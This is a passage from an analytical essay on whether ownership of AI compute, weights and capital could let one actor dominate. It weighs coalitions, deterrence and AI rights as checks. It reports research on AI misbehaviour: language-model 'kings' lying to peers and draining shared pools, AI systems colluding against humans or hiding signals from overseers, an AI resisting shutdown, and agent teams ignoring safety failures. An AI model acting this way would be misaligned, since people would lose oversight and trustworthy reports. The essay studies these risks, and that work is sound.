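Chips are the most disputed case. The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that a chip is worth using for only two or three years, while the big technology companies spread its cost over five or six. 박 (2026), in *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*, reports his estimate that the longer schedule would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. But the cloud company CoreWeave has since signed contracts into 2029 for Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this to shortages of electricity and to the equipment already in place. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites a research cluster with over 1,000 Nvidia chips whose operators had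 to replace fewer than 1 percent a year, which suggests that wear is not the problem either.

A chip that still works can lose its importance, though. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, an owner with 30 percent of the total who stopped buying would have about 9 percent after one year and under 3 percent after two. A hoard of chips therefore loses value more like meat than like land. An owner who wants to stay dominant has to keep buying, which gives rivals, lenders and customers repeated chances to stop him. If growth slowed to a few percent a year, a 30 percent share would hold its value for decades, and a leader's temporary advantage could become permanent.

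Spending on computing is unusually high for now. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings equaled 2.5 percent of the country's output in the third quarter of 2026, about double its long-run share. Epoch AI estimates that ownership of AI computing power has also become more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

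OpenAI and Anthropic have been more like clients, since they get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, by Epoch AI's account. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A client that spends this much is not poor, and several cloud companies compete to serve it. Klein says the laboratories are becoming large owners of computing power themselves. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. That forecast is bold, because Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half at the end of 2025.

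Data centers pass the test of defensibility most easily. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that just over 60 giant sites, some still under construction, have computing power equal to about 27 percent of what the world has deployed. Like salmon runs, these sites are concentrated in fixed places, so a company can guard them with fences and passwords. But because they are fixed, the company cannot move them out of reach of the government whose territory they are in.

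Model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, are much harder to keep from others than chips are. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it, and rivals can often match a model within months without the file. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares 11 models that anyone can download with eight that their makers keep private. The cheapest suitable open model finished a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable private one. Ornn sells market data on computing, so it has an interest in the subject. Open models can also be dangerous. In a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the open model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Weights therefore spread power more readily than chips do, although only someone with chips can run many copies.

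Money lets people turn one kind of stored power into another. 박 reports that Nvidia plans to work with six large financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to bring more than $500 billion of outside capital into AI computing over the long term. Someone who got rich in an unrelated business could then buy a large stake without knowing anything about AI. Burry compares the plan to the financial engineering that preceded the 2008 crisis, and if he is right, some of this stored power could vanish quickly.

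### Could ownership concentrate without limit?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn better returns. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but may be right about a future in which AI replaces labor. Until now, workers and equipment have needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and each worker earned more. If robots can swing the hammers, more capital no longer raises wages, and nearly all income eventually goes to owners.

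Ownership is already far more unequal than income. Trammell and Patel give a Gini of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They think the income Gini might settle at around 0.95 if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. It would keep rising if the rich saved more or earned higher returns, as they usually do. If an investor starts with 1 percent of the world's capital, everyone reinvests everything, and he earns 12 percent a year while the others earn 10, he owns half of the world's capital after about 255 years. If fast automation raises the returns to 120 and 100 percent, this takes about 48 years.

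Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) distinguishes a rising owners' share of income from one that approaches 100 percent. For the share to approach 100 percent, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its own loss of value and the return savers require, however many machines already exist. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, each new machine must always earn 33 percent a year. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with owners receiving 70 or 80 percent of all income. The A100 contracts weaken this argument somewhat. A chip that earns for nine years loses about 11 percent of its original cost a year on average, which lowers the required return to about 14 percent, though Zeoli notes that chips earn most of their money early. Even if accumulation stopped, a few owners who received 70 percent of all income would have plenty of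 money to pay guards.

The profits may also go to users. Trammell and Patel describe a desert where a few people own the oases. If each owner digs more wells, water becomes so cheap that the owners earn less than before and everyone else benefits. The low prices of open models suggest something similar is happening with AI. But the price of water falls because several owners are digging. A single owner could sell cheap water for years and still cut off a village that defied him.

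Trammell and Patel propose a heavy, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide. Albrecht objects that savers would build fewer machines in response, which would lower wages as long as people still have jobs. Trammell and Patel worry more about countries that refuse to join. Robot factories could move to a low-tax country, which might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to punish it. The tax alliance would be a leveling coalition of states, and it would have to act before the holdout grew that large.

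According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery doubts that today's property laws would survive if AI did everything. He has a point, since someone must enforce a claim to a data center, just as a forager's claim to extra meat lasted only as long as his neighbors respected it. The outcome then depends on who enforces the claim. Trammell and Patel note that a ruling elite with an obedient robot army could put down a revolt without popular support.

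### One government at the gate

Governments already decide who may use the most important of these resources. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on renting remote access to advanced chips, to stop companies from using data centers in other countries to get around limits on American technology (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, which took effect on November 19, a data center needs a license to use advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to a company that is based, or whose parent is based, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sending the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now requires a license, with an exception for qualifying buyers based in the United States.

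US officials could forbid a deal between a Malaysian company and a Chinese customer even if the Malaysian company owned the building, the chips and the electricity contract. Smith and Choi's patrons controlled only the land they lived on, but the US government can control access to machines it does not own, because the chips come from American suppliers or depend on American technology. The exception may also shift ownership toward American companies, since they can build in Malaysia more easily than Malaysian companies can.

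Under the rule, a Chinese company that rents chips abroad can lose them as soon as a license falls through, while a company that already has chips at home can go on using them for years. Because chips last, a country that bought them before the dispute has some protection against the supplier. The rule doesn't require any service in return for a license, but a government that grants licenses can favor its friends. Countries that resented this could agree to buy their chips elsewhere, but they would have few other suppliers, since Huawei, the obvious alternative, produces far less than Nvidia.

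## Would AI systems join a coalition against a dominant one?

A country with few chips could resist a dominant power if AI systems belonging to other people came to its aid. The dominant power might also be an AI system pursuing its own goals. In both cases, the outcome depends partly on what AI systems do when one party tries to dominate the others. Everyone in a forager camp had the same reason to fear a bully, but an AI system might have more in common with the bully than with his victims.

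### A Leviathan made of AI systems

Hendrycks makes the most direct case for such a coalition. He doubts that laws could stop an already malicious AI system, because laws matter little without enforcement. He therefore proposes that many AI systems band together against it, as Boehm's foragers did against an upstart. He calls the alliance an AI Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate violence. Its members would delegate their power in return for protection and order, and people who consented could join too.

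Hendrycks wants engineers to build ways for AI systems with different aims to cooperate openly, and to build them before they are needed. The internet began as an academic tool whose designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not fully fixed that.

Unlike Boehm's foragers, who each kept their own bow and could stay out of a quarrel, members of a Leviathan hand power to a lasting body that someone could capture. Hendrycks concedes something close to this when he writes that a Leviathan replaces the risk from one agent with risks from the whole system.

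He also says it would fail if one agent became stronger than the rest combined. He points out that power often concentrates, as wealth does, with eight billionaires owning as much as the poorest half of humanity. Weapons let a weak forager kill a strong one, but people may find no comparable weapon against an AI system with few vulnerabilities. The AI systems might also collude against people, which he thinks would be catastrophic. He still finds it plausible that a group of AI systems with differing goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful one.

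People would also have little to offer in return for protection. Hendrycks hopes for a relationship like the one between corals and algae. The coral shelters the algae and supplies compounds they need, and the algae pass on as much as 90 percent of the organic material they make. Advanced AI systems would not need people to shelter them. Engineers could design them to work properly only while people are doing well, but he expects competition to favor systems that get around this, so the design might only help for a while.

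### Whose side would they take?

Optimists expect AI systems to check each other because they will have different owners and aims, and each would lose if another took over. Pessimists expect them to unite against people. They think AI systems could compete fiercely and still agree that people should have no say, just as European powers fought one another for centuries and still divided Africa among themselves, with their rivalry doing little to protect Africans.

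The coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin helps show when each side would be right. In that model, any group with more than half the total strength can eliminate the rest, and members refuse partners who would turn on them afterward. Suppose three AI systems have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and humanity, acting together, has a strength of 2. The AI systems could eliminate humanity and then live safely with one another. But the two weaker systems would do better by joining humanity against the strongest. That coalition would have 9 of the total 14 and would be stable afterward because no member has more than half of 9. If its members divide everything in proportion to strength, the system with a strength of 3 gets a third, instead of the quarter it would get alongside the other two AI systems.

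Now suppose humanity's strength is only 0.5. If the two weaker AI systems joined humanity and won, the system with a strength of 4 would have more than half of the remaining 7.5 and could eliminate its partners. The system with a strength of 3 foresees this and refuses, so the three AI systems eliminate humanity instead. This happens once humanity's strength falls below 1, or about 8 percent of the total. Nobody has measured strengths like these, but the example suggests that people could be the weakest party and still be a useful ally if they were strong enough to affect the outcome.

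The model assumes that nobody can make a binding promise. AI systems might be able to make one, for instance by inspecting each other's code. The strongest system could then guarantee that it would never turn on the others, and the others would have less need for humans as allies. Copies of one system might not need a promise if they all want the same thing. The dispute is therefore largely about whether AI systems would have better reasons to trust each other than to trust people.

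### Can people prevent collusion?

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can make it hard for AI systems to trust each other. He first argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He considers superhuman question-answering systems that might lie. Several propose answers, others look for faults, and people choose among the answers. A deceptive answer gets through only if every system that could expose it stays quiet.

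The table summarizes the conditions he thinks make collusion easier or harder, and why he expects developers to still want the conditions that make it harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Why developers might prefer this |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few systems need to take part | Many must take part | Competing proposals improve the answers |
| It survives a few defectors | A single defector ruins it | Critics and auditors catch mistakes |
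| Systems share histories and aims | Their histories and aims differ | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs |
| Any system can contact any other | Messages pass through a few channels | Parts depend on each other less |
| Systems meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | They make single decisions and see little | Fixed models give stable results |
| All of them know these facts | They lack shared knowledge of the situation | Each needs only the information for its task |

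The third row can make a large difference to whether a plan is exposed. Suppose ten systems review a plan to deceive people, and each has a 20 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plan escapes exposure about 11 percent of the time. If all ten are copies that always decide alike, it escapes 80 percent of the time, the same as with one reviewer.

The main objection is that the systems would be much cleverer than the people who set up the arrangement. If they would all gain by cooperating, one of them might find a way that no designer had thought of, such as a signal hidden in an ordinary answer. Drexler replies that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable and that capable systems can also be used to catch each other. He is probably right about systems that answer one question at a time and forget it, but his argument is weaker for agents that work together for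 weeks. It also depends on developers building the kind of arrangement he describes, and current practice is mixed. For example, the teams tested in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) had separate roles and limited contact, but every agent in a team ran on the same model and worked in the same files.

Drexler's remedy also conflicts with Hendrycks's. AI systems that cannot talk freely, and do not know what the others know, would find it as hard to combine against a dominant system as to conspire against people. Letting them coordinate only through channels that people can read would partly resolve this conflict, and it fits Hendrycks's wish for cooperation in the open. This would depend on people, or other AI systems they trust, understanding the messages.

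### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose instead to give AI systems a stake in peace. They consider an AI that matches people at most work and has somewhat different goals. Its owner would want to shut it down or reprogram it, and it would want to prevent that, so each side has a reason to strike first.

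In one of their examples, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 percent. Suppose also that a surprise attack always succeeds and that the two sides would split everything equally if neither attacked. The table gives the people's share first and the AI's second.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
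| People attack | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 40, although each would have 50 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to attack would not help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People might give an AI system computing power in exchange for a new medicine. If such trade adds 10 to each side every year, after four years of peace each has 90, more than the 80 it would get from a surprise attack. Keeping the peace then becomes the best choice for a side that expects the other to do the same, though it is still the worst choice for a side that expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think that passing a law on AI rights could help by showing that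 people intend to cooperate.

They don't think a right to avoid shutdown would be enough by itself. The AI would gain only what people lost, so people would be tempted to withdraw the right later, and the AI would know this. They also oppose rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy, which could let an AI system gain strength quickly or in secret.

The article is about peace between people and AI, but it also bears on coalitions. An AI system with savings and contracts would depend on the courts that protect them, so it would have a reason to oppose another system that threatened to overthrow the government. This motive is an inference from the article, and it is the closest parallel in the proposal to a forager's interest in stopping a bully who may pick on him next.

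Hendrycks instead recommends that people avoid giving AI systems rights for several decades. He worries that rights would limit people's influence over which systems survive and spread. Property rights would also let an AI system store power, which few foragers could do. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make no difference for a system too weak to threaten anyone, or for one that can already win easily. For systems between these extremes, they argue, conflict is nearly certain without rights, so at worst rights would postpone it. The AI could, however, use the delay to become unbeatable. They would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and would base the penalty for a violation on how much power the AI gained from it.

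Someone would still have to collect the penalties, so the proposal seems most useful while people and their allies are strong enough to do that. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that its incentives could fail if an AI system coordinates easily with many copies of itself. The incentives also depend on people having something to sell. An AI that is better at every task may still hire people to maintain its servers if its own time is worth more elsewhere, but not if it can cheaply build machines for the job. Rights could therefore make a balance of power more peaceful, but they could not replace it.

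### Kings without rebels

Dominance hierarchies can emerge among AI agents without anyone designing them. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 separate groups of six simple agents to earn points by trial and error. The agents met in random pairs and chose to fight or yield. An agent that fought while its opponent yielded gained 5 points and the opponent lost 2, but if both fought, each lost 10. The groups settled into stable pecking orders, with 248 different orders among the 300 groups.

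The hierarchies depended on the agents recognizing their opponents, since each had to remember which ones were a threat. Hiding identities might therefore discourage dominance among AI agents, but it would also keep the weaker agents from identifying which agent to combine against. Agents in this experiment met one opponent at a time and had no way to form a coalition.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested language models in the game SovSim. Four agents share a pool that starts at $120. In each of up to 12 rounds, each agent can take up to $30. It earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of whatever everyone leaves in the pool. If less than $12 is left, the pool collapses. Otherwise, the remainder doubles, up to $120.

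In the equal version, all four agents choose at once. In the second version, one of them is a "boss" who sees what the others took before choosing. In the third, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the last, the king first tells the others, called peasants, the size of the pool, and may lie about it. All four agents in a game run on the same model. The table shows the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models Borah tested, with five games per model in each version. The last column shows how much of the remaining pool the king took in an average round of the honest version.

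| Model | Equals | With a boss | With a king | King who may lie | King's average take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Across all eleven models, the share of games that lasted was 35 percent lower with a boss than among equals, 73 percent lower with a king and 87 percent lower with a king who could lie. The models are all older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and five games each is a small sample. But the differences are large, and the results barely changed when Borah replaced labels such as "king" with neutral ones for two models.

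Part of the damage came from bad judgment. If every agent takes $15 a round, the pool fully recovers, and each earns $20 a round, or $240 over the whole game. If a king waits until three peasants have each taken $15, $75 is left. Taking all of it earns him $25 and ends the game. A selfish king who thought ahead would take $15 a round until the last round and then empty the pool, earning $245 in total. In games that lasted all 12 rounds, GPT-4o and o3 kings held back early and took a large share only at the end. Most models chose the better long-term plan when Borah asked them about it in a separate test, but many of their kings emptied the pool anyway.

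Borah also compared the kings with 19 people who had played the same role in a laboratory experiment and taken $18.16 on average. In their first round, GPT-4o kings took $17.40 and o3 kings took $12.60, but the other four models in the table took more than the people did, up to $72.60 for GPT-4o-mini. The people played only one round, so they had less reason than the models to hold back.

Kings who could lie almost always did, and 108 of their 115 announcements across the six models' games were false. Most models' kings claimed that the pool was smaller than it was, which encouraged the peasants to take less. The chance to lie also seemed to change how models reasoned. Two people read samples of the written reasoning and judged whether it showed concern for the group. When lying became possible, the share showing concern fell from 90 percent to 50 percent for GPT-4o kings and from 25 percent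 to zero for GPT-5 kings.

SovSim tests dominance but gives the other agents no means of leveling. The peasants could not talk to one another, punish the king or leave, so they could respond only by taking more or less. In a separate test, o4-mini spotted every false announcement, but its games with a lying king collapsed after about one round on average. Detecting a would-be dominant agent's lies does little good without some way to act on that knowledge. The experiment gives some reason to worry about what an AI system would do with unchecked power, but no evidence about whether others would combine to stop it.

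### Agents that can punish or expel

Some researchers have given agents the sanctions that SovSim lacks, though mostly to use against members who contribute too little. *PAVE* (2026) reports that in 2025 Piedrahita and colleagues let language-model agents choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated. Agents running on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, chose the group without it and exploited the others. Borah adds that this lowered their own payoffs as well as the group's. The extra reasoning evidently did not make these agents more willing to maintain a common defense.

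*PAVE* also describes an experiment in which GPT-4 agents sharing a resource elected a leader and voted on policy. These groups did better and lasted longer than groups without leaders. Foragers kept useful leaders too, but they could also remove bad ones, and electing a cooperative leader does not test whether the agents could do that.

Agents can also punish the wrong members. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), small models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters could fine one another in a game about contributing to a common fund. The fines did not increase cooperation at any model size, although the same rule increases cooperation among people, and agents that contributed more were punished more. This punishment of contributors was weaker in the larger models, so it may fade with scale. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in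 Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found that stronger punishment generally helped simulated agents with fixed rules preserve a shared resource when it regrew at a moderate rate. Language models were less predictable. Smaller ones often lasted longer when their prompts made them selfish, and altruistic ones sometimes harvested so little that they starved.

Voting a member out is closer to what foragers did with a bully. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents depend on a lake that can no longer support all of them, and they vote on whether to exile a peer or themselves. Agents from seven of the eight models favored their own survival over a peer's. Telling agents that the rules allowed exile, or explaining the shortage, hardly changed their willingness to remove a peer. A note about duty to the community raised their willingness to leave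 by about 36 percentage points, but raised their willingness to remove a peer by only 6.

The most encouraging result is that support for removing a peer fell by 28 points when a note told the agents that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed. Due process of this kind gives harmless members the protection that self-interest alone could not provide in the Acemoglu model. But the agents were voting on a peer who had done nothing wrong, so the experiment does not show whether they would vote against one who had. Because a few sentences can change the votes this much, whoever writes the prompts could also organize a coalition or prevent one.

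A persistent agent can also shift a group from within. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) placed agents with extreme, fixed positions among ordinary ones in four scenarios, and gives the example of a poker player who bets everything on every hand. The other agents' collective decisions often shifted, by amounts that varied with the model, the number of extremists and the setting. An agent seeking dominance might be able to break up a coalition this way without being stronger than its members.

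A direct test would combine a king with agents who can remove him. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) already includes a game in which agents can vote to remove each other. Each agent messages a few others and then names one agent to remove, and the removal happens only if enough agents name the same target. Like members of a leveling coalition, the agents must find out what the others will do, but none of them has power over the rest. Researchers could add a king with SovSim's powers to this game and see whether the peasants agreed on him as the target before the pool ran out.

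### When nobody takes charge

AI systems that disapprove of what another is doing may still leave it to others to intervene. Srinivasan and colleagues studied this in teams with no bully and no conflicting goals among their members. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost below $1,000 a patient, which was impossible. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and measured how many cases each program caught.

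With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while teams of the other models did 12 to 17 points worse than single agents. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from that of a single agent, or from the team's results on another task.

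Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes a problem is someone else's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or pass it on. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 percent of the sepsis gap, but they explained less of the gap in the news task. The coders mostly kept to their assigned parts, which is often what a user wants.

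The most effective remedies are discouraging for anyone hoping that AI agents will restrain each other as foragers did, because they relied on appointed leads rather than peers. Neither a group chat nor having the coders review each other's work reliably closed the gap. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also failed in the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. On consulting assignments, an ethics lead from outside the chain of command similarly improved results for Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap there.

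Among the Ju/'hoansi, three or more people criticized a big shot every time, and nobody had to appoint them. The AI teams did better when one member had the job of watching the others. This may be because developers train models to follow the task they are given, and all the models in the study came from Anthropic. Still, it suggests that someone would need to assign this job in advance in a coalition of AI systems. An agent that can overrule the others on safety is also well placed to dominate them, and the study did not test what a team would do if its safety lead misbehaved.

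## Who could form such a coalition among firms, states and citizens?

In the AI teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, somebody had to assign one agent to watch the others. Countries have no authority above them to assign that job. Each has its own weapons and looks after its own safety, so states resemble foragers more than firms or citizens do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, could end this arrangement and put itself at the top of a hierarchy. They add that the AI might escape control and take that position itself.

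### Sabotaging a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to respond much as foragers did to an upstart. If one country were about to gain AI that could overpower the rest, the others would sabotage the project by hacking its data centers or, as a last resort, bombing them. Since the leading countries could all do this to one another, each would have reason not to race. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

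In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is already real. They say that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too big and hot to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without people. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

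One state with good hackers could do this alone and in secret, which makes the sanction closer to a Hadza man's poisoned arrow than to Ju/'hoansi campmates mocking a big shot together. A state that acts alone doesn't have to recruit anyone, but it also has nobody to tell it that it has misjudged the target. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, worry that a state could make this mistake by attacking too early on poor intelligence about a rival's progress.

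Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who fired, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. Its rivals may not see the work or may misjudge how dangerous it is. If they attack a data center, the country can rebuild it or move the training elsewhere, and may also strike back. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

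Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by stopping a project, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who did it. They also think vague limits can deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. When Rehman's team called the threat of sabotage coercive, Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the coercion lies in bidding for total dominance. The !Kung could have given the same defense for mocking a hunter before he had ordered anyone about.

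Whether a state would carry out its threat of sabotage depends on how it weighs the risk of domination against the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a government thinks that sabotage would cut its chance of being dominated from 70 percent to 30 percent, and that a nuclear war would be five times as bad as domination. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 8 percentage points. Hacking might meet this condition, but a missile attack on a nuclear power might well not. This is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect deterrence to become dangerously unstable if AI projects grow so resistant to hacking and covert sabotage that only missiles would work.

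In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the United States leads and the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% | Its nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | It may fear retaliation |
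| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Training could continue in hardened or scattered data centers |

Together, these estimates give a chance of about 25 percent that sabotage and the threat of it will slow AI by six months or more. They are one analyst's judgment, but a plan can fail even when each step is more likely than not to succeed. A six-month delay would still matter, since Parekh puts the American lead over China at nine months.

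Other proposals rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry sturdy enough that attacking it achieves little. This is closer to Woodburn's account of equality than to Boehm's, because a country that can withstand an attack depends less on allies. But it conflicts with MAIM, because rivals can't stop a project that can survive sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening that others would see as a drastic escalation.

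### What middle powers can withhold

Most countries have neither leading AI nor the means to sabotage it safely. Many of them found out how exposed they were in June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of Mythos, its most advanced model, and of Fable, a more limited version for the public. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls.

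*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recommends that middle powers look for a chokepoint, a part of the AI supply chain that others cannot do without. Chokepoints would be most valuable if AI progress is fast and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives, because Washington would then have the means and the motive to ration access to those models.

The Netherlands has the best-known chokepoint, the company ASML, which makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former US and Dutch officials about talks between 2022 and 2024, when Washington wanted the Dutch to stop selling some of ASML's other machines to China. The Dutch would not have limited these sales when they did without American pressure. But Washington held back its strongest legal tool, a rule that extends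 American controls to foreign goods made with American technology, which one official called a "pistol on the table". It did so mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none of the former US officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

ASML gave the Netherlands little leverage over the United States because the company depends on American suppliers and technology, including a light source made by its subsidiary in San Diego. A Dutch embargo would have hurt American chipmakers, but it would have wrecked ASML's business too. Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a weaker country leverage only if the stronger country can't easily replace it, would lose more from a stoppage than the weaker one, and can't force the weaker one to give in before the stoppage hurts.

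*The Future's Not Set* acknowledges the ASML case but argues that nobody has properly tried pooling several countries' chokepoints. Pooling would help most with the last of Dylan's conditions. Europe, Japan and South Korea together supply the lithography machines, optics, wafers and much of the fast memory that American AI needs. If Washington punished the Dutch, the Japanese and Koreans could share the damage or cut off their own supplies in response. But Washington could also offer any one of them a private deal, much as a strong member in the Gavrilets model gains by winning over opponents one at a time. A treaty that took effect only after enough countries had signed would protect the early signers, but not against a member that defected later.

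Brookings prefers that middle powers make no threats, since threats would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea buy AI together for hospitals, power grids and railways, share computing power and keep their systems portable between suppliers. This would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible public funds could provide only tens of billions. Five American companies may spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone. Even Noetra, Japan's main effort to build AI for robots, would remain exposed to American law because it plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

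Brookings also expects the United States to push back, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licenses. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, would tell countries that signing an American supply-chain pact rules out "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. The department may not send the letter, but governments that have read about it may still hesitate to join other initiatives.

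Forethought instead proposes that liberal middle powers help the United States beat China and use America's need for them as leverage. This could bring results sooner than building a rival industry, but the leverage would disappear once the United States had won. The middle powers would therefore need to secure what they wanted beforehand, in a form that a much stronger country couldn't take back. They would also be helping one country that might seek dominance in order to stop another.

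### Checks inside a country

Inside a country, the weaker parties already have courts, legislatures and laws. Davidson and colleagues want to prepare these for a head of state or an executive who no longer needs human helpers. Besides the rules on military AI, they recommend that developers share their best systems with several independent stakeholders, and that AI companies' security hold up even against their own senior executives. A legislature with its own access could, for example, use a system as capable as the president's to check the president's system for hidden loyalties.

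How much military AI one person can safely control depends on who would resist. Suppose an army's robots fall under ten equal commands and a president personally directs three. He loses if the other seven unite but has an even fight if four of them wait to see who wins, like the actor with 30 percent of the world's force in the earlier example. A legal limit that assumes everyone will resist is therefore too high. Dividing the commands also gives no protection if one company's software runs all ten and is secretly built to follow the company's chief executive. With four equal suppliers, a disloyal one would control a quarter of the robots, and under the square law its strength would be one-ninth that of the other three combined.

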